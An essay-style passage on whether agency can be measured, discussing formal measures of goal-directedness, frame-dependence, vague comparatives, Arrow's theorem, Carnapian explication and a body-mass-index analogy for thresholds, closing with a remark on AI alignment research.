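The ratings also depend on the rater. Presgraves did all of them alone, mainly from public documentation. He also developed Airi, the companion program that scored highest. Airi's average of 3.86 when idle depends on treating its internal clock as something that only gives it a chance to act. Presgraves says a rater who saw the clock as an ordinary schedule would cap the affected ratings at 2. If that applied to all six dimensions on which Airi got a 4, its average would drop to 2.14.

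| | What goes in | What someone must fix first | What the result means | What zero means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A record of inputs and outputs | Possible devices and goals, and their starting probabilities | Probability that the system is an agent | Certainty that it is a device |
| Kenton and colleagues | Results of experiments on the system | The variables and how to change them | Agent or not | No number |
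| MacDermott and colleagues | The system's policy and access to its environment | The decisions and the candidate goals | How much better a goal predicts behaviour than guessing does | Random choice, or no influence on the goal |
| Everitt and colleagues | Results on a task and its parts | The task, the goal and how to estimate ability | Share of its ability that the system uses | No better than chance |
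| Presgraves | Evidence of how the system behaves | The dimensions and the tests for each level | Average level on a rubric | Does nothing without direct input |

### Choosing a frame

Every row of the table includes something that a person has to decide. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They call the set of prior choices a *reference frame*, and claim that a system has agency only relative to one. They start from four conditions for agency, based on those of Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each depends on a choice:

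1. An agent has a boundary. But when a person is using a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, an example that goes back to the physicist Niels Bohr.
2. An agent is the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. To trace an action to its source, however, we need a causal model, and we have to decide which variables go into it.
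3. An agent has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing just that, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need some principle for dismissing goals like these.
4. An agent adapts its behaviour to its goal. A program with a fixed rule for every situation does different things in different situations, so in one sense it adapts. But it never changes its rules, so in another sense it doesn't.

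In an example from Kenton and colleagues, whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether we include the process that created it. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is too cold, so by their test the thermostat isn't an agent. But if the designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. The same goes for many AI systems. The training process would adapt to a different world, but the finished program, whose rules no longer change, generally wouldn't.

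This case is weaker evidence for frame-dependence than it looks, because a thermostat and a thermostat-plus-designers are different things, so one can be an agent when the other isn't. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their argument rests on all four conditions, not only on the boundary. The program with fixed rules is a better example for them, since the program stays the same and only the standard for adaptation changes. The yellow triangle that switched balloons is also a better example, since it looked like an agent or a device depending on whether the observer allowed for changes of mind.

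Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. If you want to know whether your thermostat will still control the temperature after its heater is rewired, you have a good reason to leave its designers out of the frame. Something can also depend on a frame and still be a quantity. A passenger asleep on a train has a speed of zero relative to the carriage and perhaps 100 km/h relative to the ground, and both figures are correct. Physicists have exact rules for converting one speed into the other, but nobody has such rules for agency. Abel and colleagues leave even a mathematical definition of a frame to later work.

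### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples target MacDermott's formula. If the grid has no cheese, a mouse desperately searching for cheese does no better than one wandering about, and both score zero.

That would be a serious fault in a measure of how much the mouse wants cheese, but it is less serious in a measure of evidence, which is how MacDermott and colleagues say we should treat the score. They point out that a lack of evidence for a goal needn't mean there is no goal.

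How finely to describe a goal is a harder problem. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, relief from hunger, or just something yellow. If the cheese is the only yellow thing in the grid, "it wants cheese" and "it wants something yellow" predict the same moves and get the same score. An experimenter could add a lemon to tell these two goals apart, but would then have to distinguish wanting cheese from wanting any food that smells like it, and so on with no obvious end. With a second mouse, each mouse's best move may also depend on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out.

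Looking for goals inside the system might avoid these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a program to work out from a network's weights (its internal numerical settings) which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. Arghal and colleagues had more success with GPT-OSS-20B. They used the model's internal activity to decode a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal square.

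The two results don't conflict, because one concerns a network's weights and the other concerns its activity while it works on a problem. But Arghal's result doesn't fully answer the objection. A model can represent a square without aiming for it, just as you can know where the post office is without wanting to go there. To show that the square is the model's goal, we still have to connect this representation to what the model does, so we again have to ask which description of the goal fits best.

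The anthropologist Laura Ahearn wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". Timaite and Castelle quote her in *Agents without Agency* and agree that it isn't useful to speak of having more or less agency. They regard agency as a status that people give to one another, and sometimes to machines, and that can change with the observer and the situation. Anthropologists can study whom speakers treat as an agent in languages such as Samoan, which mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". Timaite and Castelle also suspect that talk of "increasingly agentic" AI helps companies shift the blame for what their products do.

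This is a plausible account of responsibility. If an airline's chatbot promises a refund, people have to decide whether the promise was the chatbot's or the airline's, and they can't settle that by measuring the chatbot. The account is much less convincing for steering outcomes towards a goal, because a working thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees whether or not anybody thinks of it as an agent. Ahearn and the builders of formal measures are largely using the word "agency" for two different things.

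The best reply to all these critics is that a measure makes an interpretation explicit. A proper report would say that a mouse has 0.13 nats of goal-directedness *towards cheese, judging by which way it goes in this grid*. Leaving out that qualification is misleading. Someone who thinks the mouse is actually after yellow things can put that goal into the formula and look for a grid in which the two scores differ. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools in this way, provided that researchers state their assumptions prominently and apply the measures only where they are appropriate.

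But making a choice explicit doesn't justify it. The method of MacDermott and colleagues can search many goals for the one that best predicts what a system does. If those goals include performing exactly the actions the system performs, then every system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score. A language model that always gave the same output for the same input would count as perfectly directed towards writing the text it writes. MacDermott and colleagues exclude such goals by considering only what the actions bring about. That is sensible, but the reason for it comes from our idea of what a goal is, not from the formula.

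### Relative is not the same as vague

Frame-dependence can be mistaken for evidence that agency has no sharp boundary, because in both cases the facts about a system don't seem to settle whether it is an agent. We can tell the two apart by fixing the frame and checking whether any doubt remains. A passenger asleep on a moving train is moving relative to the ground but not relative to the carriage, and neither statement is a borderline case. "Tall" still has borderline cases after we fix a comparison group.

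By this test, the thermostat in the altered heater example is not a borderline case, because it clearly fails Kenton's test on its own and clearly passes it together with the process that created it. People who argue about the thermostat without saying whether they are including that process may feel that nothing could settle the matter, but specifying this would settle it.

A supervaluationist might treat the possible frames as sharpenings of the word "agent". "The thermostat is an agent" would then be neither true nor false when nobody has specified a frame, just as "the bacterium is an agent" was when nobody had specified the weights and the threshold. This reasonably describes careless talk, but it doesn't make frame-dependence a kind of vagueness, because a speaker who names an exact frame has said something definite.

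Many frames are inexact. Abel and colleagues include in the frame a choice of which changes in behaviour count as *meaningful* adaptation, and a system that adapts only a little could be a borderline case. Agency can therefore be both relative to a frame and vague. We can discover the vagueness only by fixing a frame and looking for hard cases within it, not by pointing out that a different frame would give a different answer.

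Agency can still come in degrees even if its measure depends on the frame. If the goal is cheese and the decision is which direction to go, a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time is more goal-directed than one that succeeds 75%, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But the formula doesn't specify how many nats something needs to count as an agent.

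## Is "more of an agent than" itself a definite relation?

Once we have fixed a goal and a decision, anyone can work out which of two mice is more goal-directed. Comparing the agency of a chess program and a bacterium is harder, because the program plans better and the bacterium is more persistent. If agency comes in precise degrees, there must be a definite answer to which has more. There probably isn't one in this case, though there is for some other comparisons of agency.

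### Can comparatives be vague?

"Taller than" is exact although "tall" is vague, and many linguists, including Christopher Kennedy, assume that other comparatives are exact too. Silk argues in *Comparative Vagueness* that some are vague.

Suppose you like sugar in your coffee but don't care exactly how much. Adding one microgram never seems to make a cup tastier than your usual one if it wasn't already. Yet if we keep adding micrograms, we do reach a tastier cup. So "tastier than your usual cup" gives rise to a sorites paradox, even though only the sugar varies.

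Silk's explanation is that a cup must have noticeably more sugar to count as tastier. If f is the amount of sugar and ε is the margin that matters to you, then:

> x is tastier than y if and only if f(x) − f(y) > ε

If the margin is 0.3 teaspoons, cups with 1.0 and 1.2 teaspoons are equally tasty, and so are cups with 1.2 and 1.4, but the cup with 1.4 is tastier than the cup with 1.0. If nothing settles the exact margin, "tastier" is vague. "Taller" isn't vague in this way, because any difference in height, however small, makes one person taller than another.

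"More agency" could be an exact comparison or a vague one. Two navigation programs might differ only in that one plans a thousandth of a second further ahead. If every difference in foresight counts, that program has more agency, and the comparison is as exact as one of height. If a difference counts only when it matters to what a system can achieve, the comparison is vague, even though only one feature varies. Anyone who equates agency with the score on a formal measure has chosen to count every difference.

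A comparison can also be unclear because we haven't settled what we are comparing. Rosanna Keefe gives the example of a woman who is taller than someone else only if her hair counts as part of her. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, reply that the vagueness lies in the woman's name, not in "taller". The same goes for a thermostat that has more agency than another device only if we count its designers as part of it. But even if we specify exactly what the bacterium and the chess program include, we may still not know how to rank them.

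### What we can rank without weights

The invented scores for flexibility of means, planning and persistence of goal give us six pairs to compare.

| Pair | Flexibility | Planning | Persistence | Same order on any weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, chess program | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.2 | Yes |
| Person, bacterium | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.8 | Yes |
| Person, thermostat | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.0 | 0.9, 0.8 | Yes |
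| Bacterium, thermostat | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.0 | 0.8, 0.8 | Yes |
| Chess program, bacterium | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.8 | No |
| Chess program, thermostat | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.0 | 0.2, 0.8 | No |

One system *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every feature and higher on at least one. The person dominates all the others, and the bacterium dominates the thermostat. If every feature has a positive weight, a system that dominates another has the higher weighted average.

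Comparing a person with a bacterium this way depends on having settled which features count towards agency. If surviving being frozen counted, some bacteria would outscore people on it, so a person would no longer match or beat them on every feature.

The bacterium ranks above the chess program when persistence gets enough extra weight, as in the earlier table of sharpenings. If flexibility and planning share the remaining weight equally, this happens when persistence has about 43% of the total, and the thermostat ranks above the chess program at 52%.

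Suppose persistence can reasonably get anywhere from a third to a half of the weight. The chess program then definitely has more agency than the thermostat, because it scores higher on every weighting in that range, even though it doesn't dominate the thermostat. The person definitely ranks highest and the thermostat lowest, with the bacterium and the chess program between them but not definitely ranked against each other.

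Mathematicians call a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked a *partial order*. If agency has several dimensions, it has a definite partial order, made up of the comparisons that hold on every admissible weighting. A full order, which ranks every pair, requires someone to choose the weights, and the facts about the systems don't seem to determine which weights to choose. The partial order may also have borderline cases. If there is no fact about whether giving persistence 52% of the weight is admissible, there is also no fact about whether the chess program is definitely ahead of the thermostat.

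### What to say about the unranked pairs

The bacterium and the chess program don't seem to have exactly the same amount of agency. If they did, the slightest improvement to the bacterium would put it ahead, which is hard to believe. Chang (2002) discusses this kind of reasoning as the "Small-Improvement Argument" in *The Possibility of Parity*. It leaves at least three explanations.

One possibility is that "more" is vague. Broome (2009), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, thinks there is no determinate answer to whether Salisbury Cathedral or Stonehenge is more impressive. On this view, every way of making "more agency" exact ranks the bacterium and the chess program, but the rankings differ. It is therefore definitely true that one of them has at least as much agency as the other, but it is indeterminate which.

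Chang's own explanation is that there is a fourth relation besides more, less and equal, which she calls being *on a par*. Mozart and Michelangelo may be on a par in creativity. To show that they are comparable at all, she imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad one, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is clearly comparable with the bad sculptor, since he is far more creative. If such a small change can't make comparable things incomparable, we can work back up the line and conclude that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this is a sorites argument, which exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with".

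The remaining explanation is plain incomparability, on which neither system has more agency, they aren't equal, and no other relation links them. In its simplest form, this view allows comparisons only where one system dominates, which is too strict. A device could score 0.91 for persistence and 0 for everything else. The person, with 0.9 on all three, doesn't dominate it but surely has more agency. The device would rank higher only if persistence had about 99% of the weight.

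### How to tell the explanations apart

We can compare the bacterium with a series of improving chess programs. The first program scores 0.4 for flexibility, 0.1 for planning and 0.2 for persistence, so the bacterium dominates it. In tiny steps, we raise planning to 0.9, then flexibility to 0.5, then persistence to 0.8. The final program dominates the bacterium. If the three scores have equal weight, the program overtakes the bacterium when its planning passes 0.7. If persistence counts double, it overtakes only later, when its persistence passes 0.35.

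If "more" is vague, the programs between those two points are borderline cases, and later ones have a better claim to count as more of an agent than the bacterium because more weightings rank them above it. If parity or incomparability is correct, there is a stretch where each program definitely has neither more agency than the bacterium, nor less, nor the same amount. Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, argues that such a stretch would interrupt what looks like steady progress, but admits that this evidence is inconclusive.

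Broome used to have a stronger argument, based on a "collapsing principle". Suppose it's definitely false that a brick is more of an agent than a bacterium, but not definitely false that the bacterium is more of an agent than the brick. The principle then implies that the bacterium is definitely more of an agent. But suppose agency is vague and all-or-nothing, so that agents are "more of an agent" only than non-agents. If we make "agent" precise in a way that excludes the bacterium, it ties with the brick, so it isn't *definitely* more of an agent. Broome now accepts a counterexample of this form, which Luke Elson devised about large countries and holidays. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* still defends the vagueness view without the principle.

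Another test is whether a series of judgements can be mistaken as a whole. Broome discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who must choose between caring for his mother and leaving wartime France to join the Free French. Suppose the student turns down a fairly safe journey to stay with his mother, and the next day chooses a more dangerous journey over staying. He ends up on the dangerous journey when he could have taken the safer one. On the vagueness view, he must have chosen wrongly at least once, because no single way of making "better" exact supports both choices. Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, thinks that two such choices can both be rational, because people need the freedom to change direction in life.

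This test favours vagueness in the case of agency. If someone says that the chess program has more agency than the bacterium, and then says that a slightly less flexible bacterium has more agency than the same program, they have mistakenly switched weightings. We don't need to be free to do this, because we don't choose how much agency a bacterium has.

Chang also asks whether a ruling would settle the matter. Declaring that banking is a better career than interior design doesn't settle which is better, but Chang thinks that a similar ruling about a borderline bald man would settle whether he is bald. Critics doubt this, since the ruling might only give "bald" a new meaning. If researchers declared that persistence counts double, that would mostly settle which system is better at steering outcomes. It might leave much unsettled about which system deserves more protection, but that question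 is about how we should treat them.

Chang proposes parity only for normative comparisons, such as those of careers, reasons or evidence, and accepts that one length or weight can only be greater than, smaller than or equal to another. If agency is a capacity to steer outcomes, it is like length and weight in this respect, so vagueness seems the best explanation for most of the unranked pairs, though it need not explain all of them. Rabinowicz's *Incommensurability and vagueness* (2009) describes a model of value in which some comparisons are vague and others fail for different reasons.

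### Why not just combine the features?

A fixed rule for turning the features into one ranking would remove the problem, but reasonable requirements for such a rule can conflict. Suppose three systems rank as follows:

| Feature | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | A | B | C |
| Planning | B | C | A |
| Persistence | C | A | B |

If we count one system as more of an agent than another when it scores higher on most features, then A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A, so the ranking is circular.

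Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. His theorem is about combining people's preferences, but D’Ambrosio and Hedden apply it to the dimensions of words like "healthy" and "athletic". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists four conditions, which we can restate for agency:

1. The rule works for every possible combination of scores.
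2. If one system scores higher than another on every feature, it ranks higher overall.
3. The order of two systems depends only on how those two score.
4. No single feature always decides the order by itself.

Arrow also assumed that the rule gives a complete ranking without circles, and that it uses only the order of the systems on each feature, not how far apart they are or whether a gap in planning is bigger than a gap in persistence. With three or more systems and at least two features, no rule can meet all of these conditions.

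D'Ambrosio and Hedden don't conclude that words with several dimensions are incoherent, since we use them successfully all the time. One response is to give up the complete ranking and rely on dominance, but they think this leaves far too many pairs unranked. They prefer to use more information about each feature. If we can compare the size of a step in planning with the size of a step in persistence, we can add up weighted scores and satisfy the four conditions. We assumed this in our weighted averages when we treated 0.1 of planning as comparable to 0.1 of persistence.

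If each feature has a true zero and no negative values, we can multiply the scores instead, which doesn't require us to compare steps. The chess program gets 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09, and the bacterium gets 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.032. If we square persistence to give it more weight, the program gets 0.018 and the bacterium gets 0.0256, which reverses their order again. The thermostat gets 0 both times because it can't plan at all, so multiplication settles that it ranks below the chess program, but the order of the program and the bacterium still depends on the weights.

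Richer scales therefore avoid Arrow's result, but we still have to choose how to weight the dimensions and whether to add or multiply. D'Ambrosio and Hedden tentatively conclude that comparatives with several dimensions are often vague. Their approach is compatible with supervaluation, epistemicism and degrees of truth.

### Reporting a profile instead

Some researchers describe each system's agency by a profile of several scores and don't combine them. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses five dimensions:

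- *Goal-directedness*: seeking out certain states and maintaining them despite disturbances.
- *Autonomy*: starting to act without being told to, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
- *Efficacy*: affecting the world without someone else's help.
- *Planning*: making decisions that depend on one another over a long period.
- *Intentionality*: acting for reasons.

Dung gives two readings of "system A has higher agency than system B". The speaker may have one dimension in mind and should say which. Otherwise, the statement is true if A dominates B, meaning that A scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. Dung doesn't assume that it always makes sense to ask which of two systems has more agency.

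This makes some comparisons definite, but it has a consequence most people would reject. Dung says that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, lack efficacy but score high on everything else. Bacteria have at least a little efficacy, because they move and affect their surroundings unaided. If dominance is the only way to have more agency overall, a person with locked-in syndrome doesn't have more agency than a bacterium. We can avoid this consequence by also counting comparisons that hold on every reasonable weighting.

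López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, propose six measures for biological agency and explicitly decline to combine them into a single score. Three of them matter most for whether something is an agent:

- The *Semantic Closure Index* is the share of the machinery linking a system's sensing to its actions that the system makes or maintains itself.
- *Measurement–Control Complementarity* is how much sensing helps to predict later action, and action to predict later sensing.
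- The *Anticipatory Modulation Index* is how much better we can predict what a system does once we know its internal states that concern the future.

The others concern how a system creates new possibilities for action, whether it keeps producing novelty, and how efficiently it learns while staying alive. López-Díaz and Gershenson expect an ordinary machine to do well on skill and badly on closure, and a living cell to do well on closure. They also arrange autonomy, goal-directedness, agency and related conditions in a partial order, where some conditions can't be ranked against each other. They call this incomparability "a substantive result, not a defect of the taxonomy".

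Keeping the measures separate still leaves some weights to choose, because some of the measures are themselves weighted averages. Suppose a cell makes two of the three pieces of machinery it needs and gets the third from its host. Its Semantic Closure Index is 0.67 if all three matter equally to its survival, but 0.5 if the borrowed piece matters twice as much as each other piece. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose estimating these weights by experiment, such as by disrupting each piece and measuring the harm. This is better than guessing, but researchers still have to decide what kind of harm to measure.

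### Borderline agents in a space of many dimensions

We can't tell whether a system is an agent even from its exact profile. Collins's account of gender as a sorites paradox with many dimensions is a useful model because there can be many gradual routes between two clear cases. For example, we can turn the person into the thermostat by removing planning and then flexibility, or the other way round, and finally reducing persistence slightly.

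Suppose everyone agrees that an agent needs an average score of at least 0.5. The table shows where each route reaches that threshold.

| Route | Equal weights | Persistence counts double |
|---|---|---|
| Planning goes first | Flexibility has fallen to 0.6 | Flexibility has fallen to 0.2 |
| Flexibility goes first | Planning has fallen to 0.5 | Planning has fallen to 0.1 |

The systems between these points on each route are borderline cases, even though we know all their scores and have agreed on the threshold. A threshold would be enough to make "agent" exact if there were only one dimension, but with several, people also have to agree on the weights.

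## Does a continuous measure answer the family-resemblance argument?

Someone who builds measures of agency may be unimpressed by the family-resemblance argument. Even if people, bacteria, companies and chess programs share no feature that makes them all agents, and nobody can say where agency begins, we can still put them all on a continuous scale. If their scores help us predict what they will do when something gets in their way, it's hard to see what a definition would add. Biologists do good work without an agreed definition of life.

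Whether this reply works depends on what we take the argument to show. It might show that agents share no defining feature, that "agent" has no settled boundary, or that nobody has settled how much each feature counts.

### One quantity behind many cases

Temperature explains most of our uses of the word "warm", even though a bonfire, a fever and a July afternoon are warm from different causes. Before there were thermometers, someone might have mistakenly argued that warm things are alike only in overlapping ways. A single quantity could also explain our uses of "agent". If people, bacteria and companies all count as agents because each can get around enough obstacles, they share a feature that explains why the word applies, and the family-resemblance argument fails.

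But in that case, the reply would have supplied a definition of agency, even though it was meant to show that we don't need one. If a single quantity makes things agents, we can define agency as having that quantity.

An exact number doesn't show that the quantity it is supposed to measure exists. We could add each person's height in metres to their number of siblings and get an exact figure that measures nothing of interest. Temperature is different, because thermometers that work in different ways give nearly the same readings, and those readings fit laws that relate temperature to pressure and volume.

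Measures of agency don't yet agree like this. A programming assistant that puts all its ability into every task it gets and then waits for the next one would score close to 1 on the measure that divides a system's results by what its abilities allow. But on Presgraves's scale, a system that acts only when prompted would score badly, even if it could replace whole organisational functions. On López-Díaz and Gershenson's theory, an agent in the strong sense must also adjust what it does in light of things that haven't happened yet. A system that only restores itself after disturbances doesn't qualify, even if it is robust, adaptive and self-maintaining.

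Early thermometers disagreed too, so measures of agency may converge as they improve. For now, they seem to be measuring several quantities.

### The sorites paradox in decimals

Suppose researchers do agree on a single measure, and the person scores 0.900 on it and the thermostat 0.300. We can then line up 601 systems from the person to the thermostat, each scoring 0.001 less than the one before, and run the sorites argument again. If the person is an agent, and a difference of 0.001 can never separate an agent from a non-agent, then the thermostat is an agent too.

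The scale does not weaken the premise that such a small loss never matters. If anything, the premise is more tempting now that we know exactly how small the difference is. With four decimal places, the row would have 6,001 systems, each closer to its neighbour, and the premise would be more tempting still.

We could block the argument by stipulating that agents score at least 0.5, but the scale gives us no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.499. We could also count anything with a non-zero score as an agent, but then we would have to count the thermostat. Either way, we have to choose the threshold ourselves, just as we would without the measure.

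### Choosing the measure

A measure also doesn't settle how much each feature counts, because whoever built the measure had already decided that. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, the philosopher Arne Naess considered one expression more precise than another if, roughly, it allows only some of the interpretations that the other allows. Adopting a measure makes "agent" more precise in this sense.

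Our earlier example had two admissible weightings and two admissible thresholds, 0.5 and 0.6. Suppose we choose a weighting and leave the threshold open.

| Measure | Bacterium | Chess program |
|---|---|---|
| None chosen | Borderline | Borderline |
| Equal weights | Not an agent | Borderline |
| Persistence counts double | Borderline | Not an agent |

Researchers can rule out a borderline case just by choosing a measure. One who chooses equal weights can say that the bacterium clearly isn't an agent and point to its score, and a colleague who counts persistence double can say the same about the chess program.

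Similar choices arise within a single feature. The metrics that Lassiter and Bent collect include a standard score for navigation. A failed trip gets 0, a successful trip gets the shortest possible distance divided by the distance travelled, and the score is the average over all trips. A robot that always arrives but travels twice as far as necessary scores 0.5, the same as a robot that gets lost on half its trips and takes the shortest route on the rest. Someone waiting for a delivery would probably prefer the first robot.

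Another metric scores how well a program uses tools. It adds 1 point for each best use of a tool, subtracts 1 for each misuse and half a point each time the program overlooks a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. Over 20 opportunities, a program with 14 best uses and 6 misuses scores 0.40, and one with 13 best uses and 7 oversights scores 0.475. Counting only the best uses would rank the first program higher.

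### Replacing the question

The best defence of the measure is to stop trying to answer the old question. Rudolf Carnap, one of the leading logical empiricists of the twentieth century, called this *explication*: replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that does its useful work better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains, he wanted the new concept to meet four requirements, each as a matter of degree:

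- *Similarity*: we can use it in most of the cases where we used the old one.
- *Exactness*: it has clear rules of use.
- *Fruitfulness*: it helps us to state laws or to build theories.
- *Simplicity*: it is no more complicated than the other requirements demand.

Carnap noticed that scientific concepts often develop from a yes-or-no word ("warm") to a comparison ("warmer than") and then to a number ("25 degrees"). A physicist who knows that water is at 25 degrees doesn't need to ask whether it is warm. Similarly, someone who knows a robot's score on a measure of agency may not need to ask whether it is an agent.

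Explication can overrule clear cases. People used to count whales as fish, but biologists found it useful to exclude them. Explication can also replace one word with several concepts, none of them uniquely correct. Carnap gave two for "confirmed". Evidence confirms a hypothesis in one sense if it makes the hypothesis more probable than some threshold, and in another if it raises the probability at all. Carl Hempel had derived an absurd result from apparent truisms about confirmation, namely that every statement confirms every other. Carnap showed that some of the truisms were about the first sense and some about the second. "Agent" may also need two exact concepts, one for systems that have a lot of agency and another for systems that have any at all.

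Exactness is easy to achieve, but Carnap also required fruitfulness, which the existing measures of agency lack. Temperature proved fruitful in physics because it features in laws, and nobody has found laws of that kind for scores of agency. Requiring such laws may be too demanding. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson’s Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, argues that fruitfulness depends on what the researchers are trying to do. In 2006, astronomers defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is nearly round and has cleared its neighbourhood. Their definition excluded Pluto and gave them a consistent way of classifying objects, although "planet" features in no major law. A measure of agency could be fruitful in this more modest way if it predicted, for example, which programs would look for a way round a blocked website.

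Researchers can test for similarity as well. Pinder describes an experiment in which Jonah Schupbach showed people balls drawn from one of two urns and asked how well each urn would explain the draws. Schupbach compared their answers with several formulas for explanatory power and found that one matched best. A similar experiment could check whether any measure of agency matches people's judgements of which systems have more of it.

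### Has the subject changed?

Peter Strawson objected that this method changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder sets out the argument behind the joke. Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke, and neither seems mistaken. It can't be both warm and cold, so perhaps it has no such property. If we talk only about temperature, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer can show that one of them is wrong. But we still don't know what was wrong with the original reasoning about warmth, or why it seemed so convincing. Strawson thought a solution has to explain both.

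The same objection applies to the sorites paradox. If "agent" now means "scores at least 0.5", the premise that a loss of 0.001 never matters is false, since a system at 0.500 is an agent and one at 0.499 isn't. But this doesn't explain why the premise seemed true when "agent" had its ordinary meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about whether removing one head from a two-headed man decapitates him. We could stipulate that "decapitate" means "remove a head", but we would then be discussing something else under the same name.

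Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many things but too crude for some. Nobody, he said, accuses a bacteriologist who cuts thin slices with a microtome of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Patrick Maher answers that the bacteriologist never had a problem about pocketknives, but Strawson's philosopher does want to understand ordinary language.

So whether a score can replace the word "agent" depends on what we want to know. An engineer who asks how long a robot will keep trying to open a locked door can use the score without losing anything, but the score doesn't help a philosopher explain why we hesitate to call a bacterium an agent.

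Pinder also distinguishes full explication, which drops the old concept from the theory, from partial explication, which keeps both. Strawson's charge applies mainly to full explication. If we keep both concepts, we can prove something about the exact one and then ask whether it also holds for the ordinary one. For example, if we prove that any system above a certain score will try to get around a blocked route, we have some reason to expect the same of ordinary agents, if the two concepts match well in other cases.

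### An exact index of obesity

Doctors have already tried replacing a vague word, "obese", with a number. They commonly diagnose obesity at a body mass index (BMI) of 30, where BMI is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. A man who is 1.8 metres tall reaches 30 at 97.2 kilograms, so if he weighs slightly less than that, drinking a glass of water can put him over the threshold.

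"Obese" has borderline cases, even though "has a BMI of at least 30" has none apart from the difficulty of weighing people exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the calculation leaves some cases open, and that weight-for-height charts do too, because they ignore factors such as the ratio of fat to muscle.

Some disagreements between BMI and the word "obese" come from errors in the index, not from vagueness in the word. A bodybuilder with a BMI of 31 and very little fat is clearly not obese, so BMI misclassifies him. *Clinical evaluation and treatment of obesity in women across selected life stages* adds that one patient with a BMI of 37 may have no complications while another at 28 already has severe metabolic disease.

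A commission convened by a Lancet journal therefore proposed a new definition. *Definition and diagnostic criteria of clinical obesity* (2025) defines clinical obesity as an illness in which excess fat directly harms the organs or tissues. *The lancet commission obesity categories, excess adiposity, and BMI discordance* reports that researchers who applied the new criteria in Beijing found clinical obesity in some people with a BMI below 24, and none in some people at 28 or above. Doctors had used BMI, an exact number, for decades and still had to argue about what they wanted it to measure. The new definition will have hard cases too, since organs can work slightly less well than they should.

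A measure of agency might misclassify a clear case, as BMI does with a bodybuilder, or its score might be accurate and still leave us unsure whether the system is an agent.

### Thresholds for a purpose

Doctors manage without knowing exactly where obesity begins, because they can choose thresholds for particular purposes. According to *Ethnicity-specific BMI cutoffs for obesity based on type 2 diabetes risk*, the BMI threshold of 30 came from studies of how BMI relates to mortality in white populations in Europe and the United States. Because South Asian and Chinese people tend to develop type 2 diabetes at a lower BMI, British guidance recommends offering them help with diet and exercise from 27.5. *Body Mass Index and Mortality From All Causes and Major Causes* reports that a World Health Organization consultation found no clear cut-off for obesity in Asians, yet set 23 as a sign of increased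 risk and 27.5 as a sign of high risk.

Brun (2015) separates explication, which serves a theory, from making a word more exact for purely practical reasons. These medical thresholds seem to be largely of the practical kind, and thresholds for agency could be too. Suppose a company has to decide which programs need a human supervisor. Supervision costs £100 a week and prevents all damage, and an unsupervised program with a score of *s* causes £500 × *s* of damage a week on average. Supervision is then worth paying for when:

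> 500 × *s* > 100, or *s* > 0.2

If supervisors start charging £200, the threshold rises to 0.4. A program that scores 0.3 then no longer needs a supervisor, although it is as much of an agent as before. The threshold depends on costs and damage, so it doesn't show where agency begins, but the company can apply it without knowing that.

Some decisions need no threshold. The company could check 30% of the actions of a program that scores 0.3 and 31% of the actions of one that scores 0.31, so that very similar programs get very similar treatment. *Indications for Metabolic and Bariatric Surgery* (2022) quotes a 1991 statement by an American panel that the risk of illness from obesity is "proportional to the degree of overweight". Advice about diet can vary with that risk, but a surgeon must either operate or not, just as a company must either connect a program to the power grid or not.

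Even a continuous measure of agency depends on how much weight each feature gets. If one measure gives a program 0.3 and another gives it 0.6, a company using it still has to decide how many of the program's actions to check.

### Does alignment have to wait?

These distinctions matter in a dispute among people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Some say "we are confused about agency", often as a reason to delay building more powerful AI until mathematicians have a better theory.

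The blog post *We are confused about agency* questions its own title. Its writer is about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong word, because economics, statistics and computer science already have powerful concepts for describing agents. The writer compares agency to life, which takes many forms through many mechanisms. The post recommends working on narrower problems, such as what it takes for one system to reliably let another correct it.

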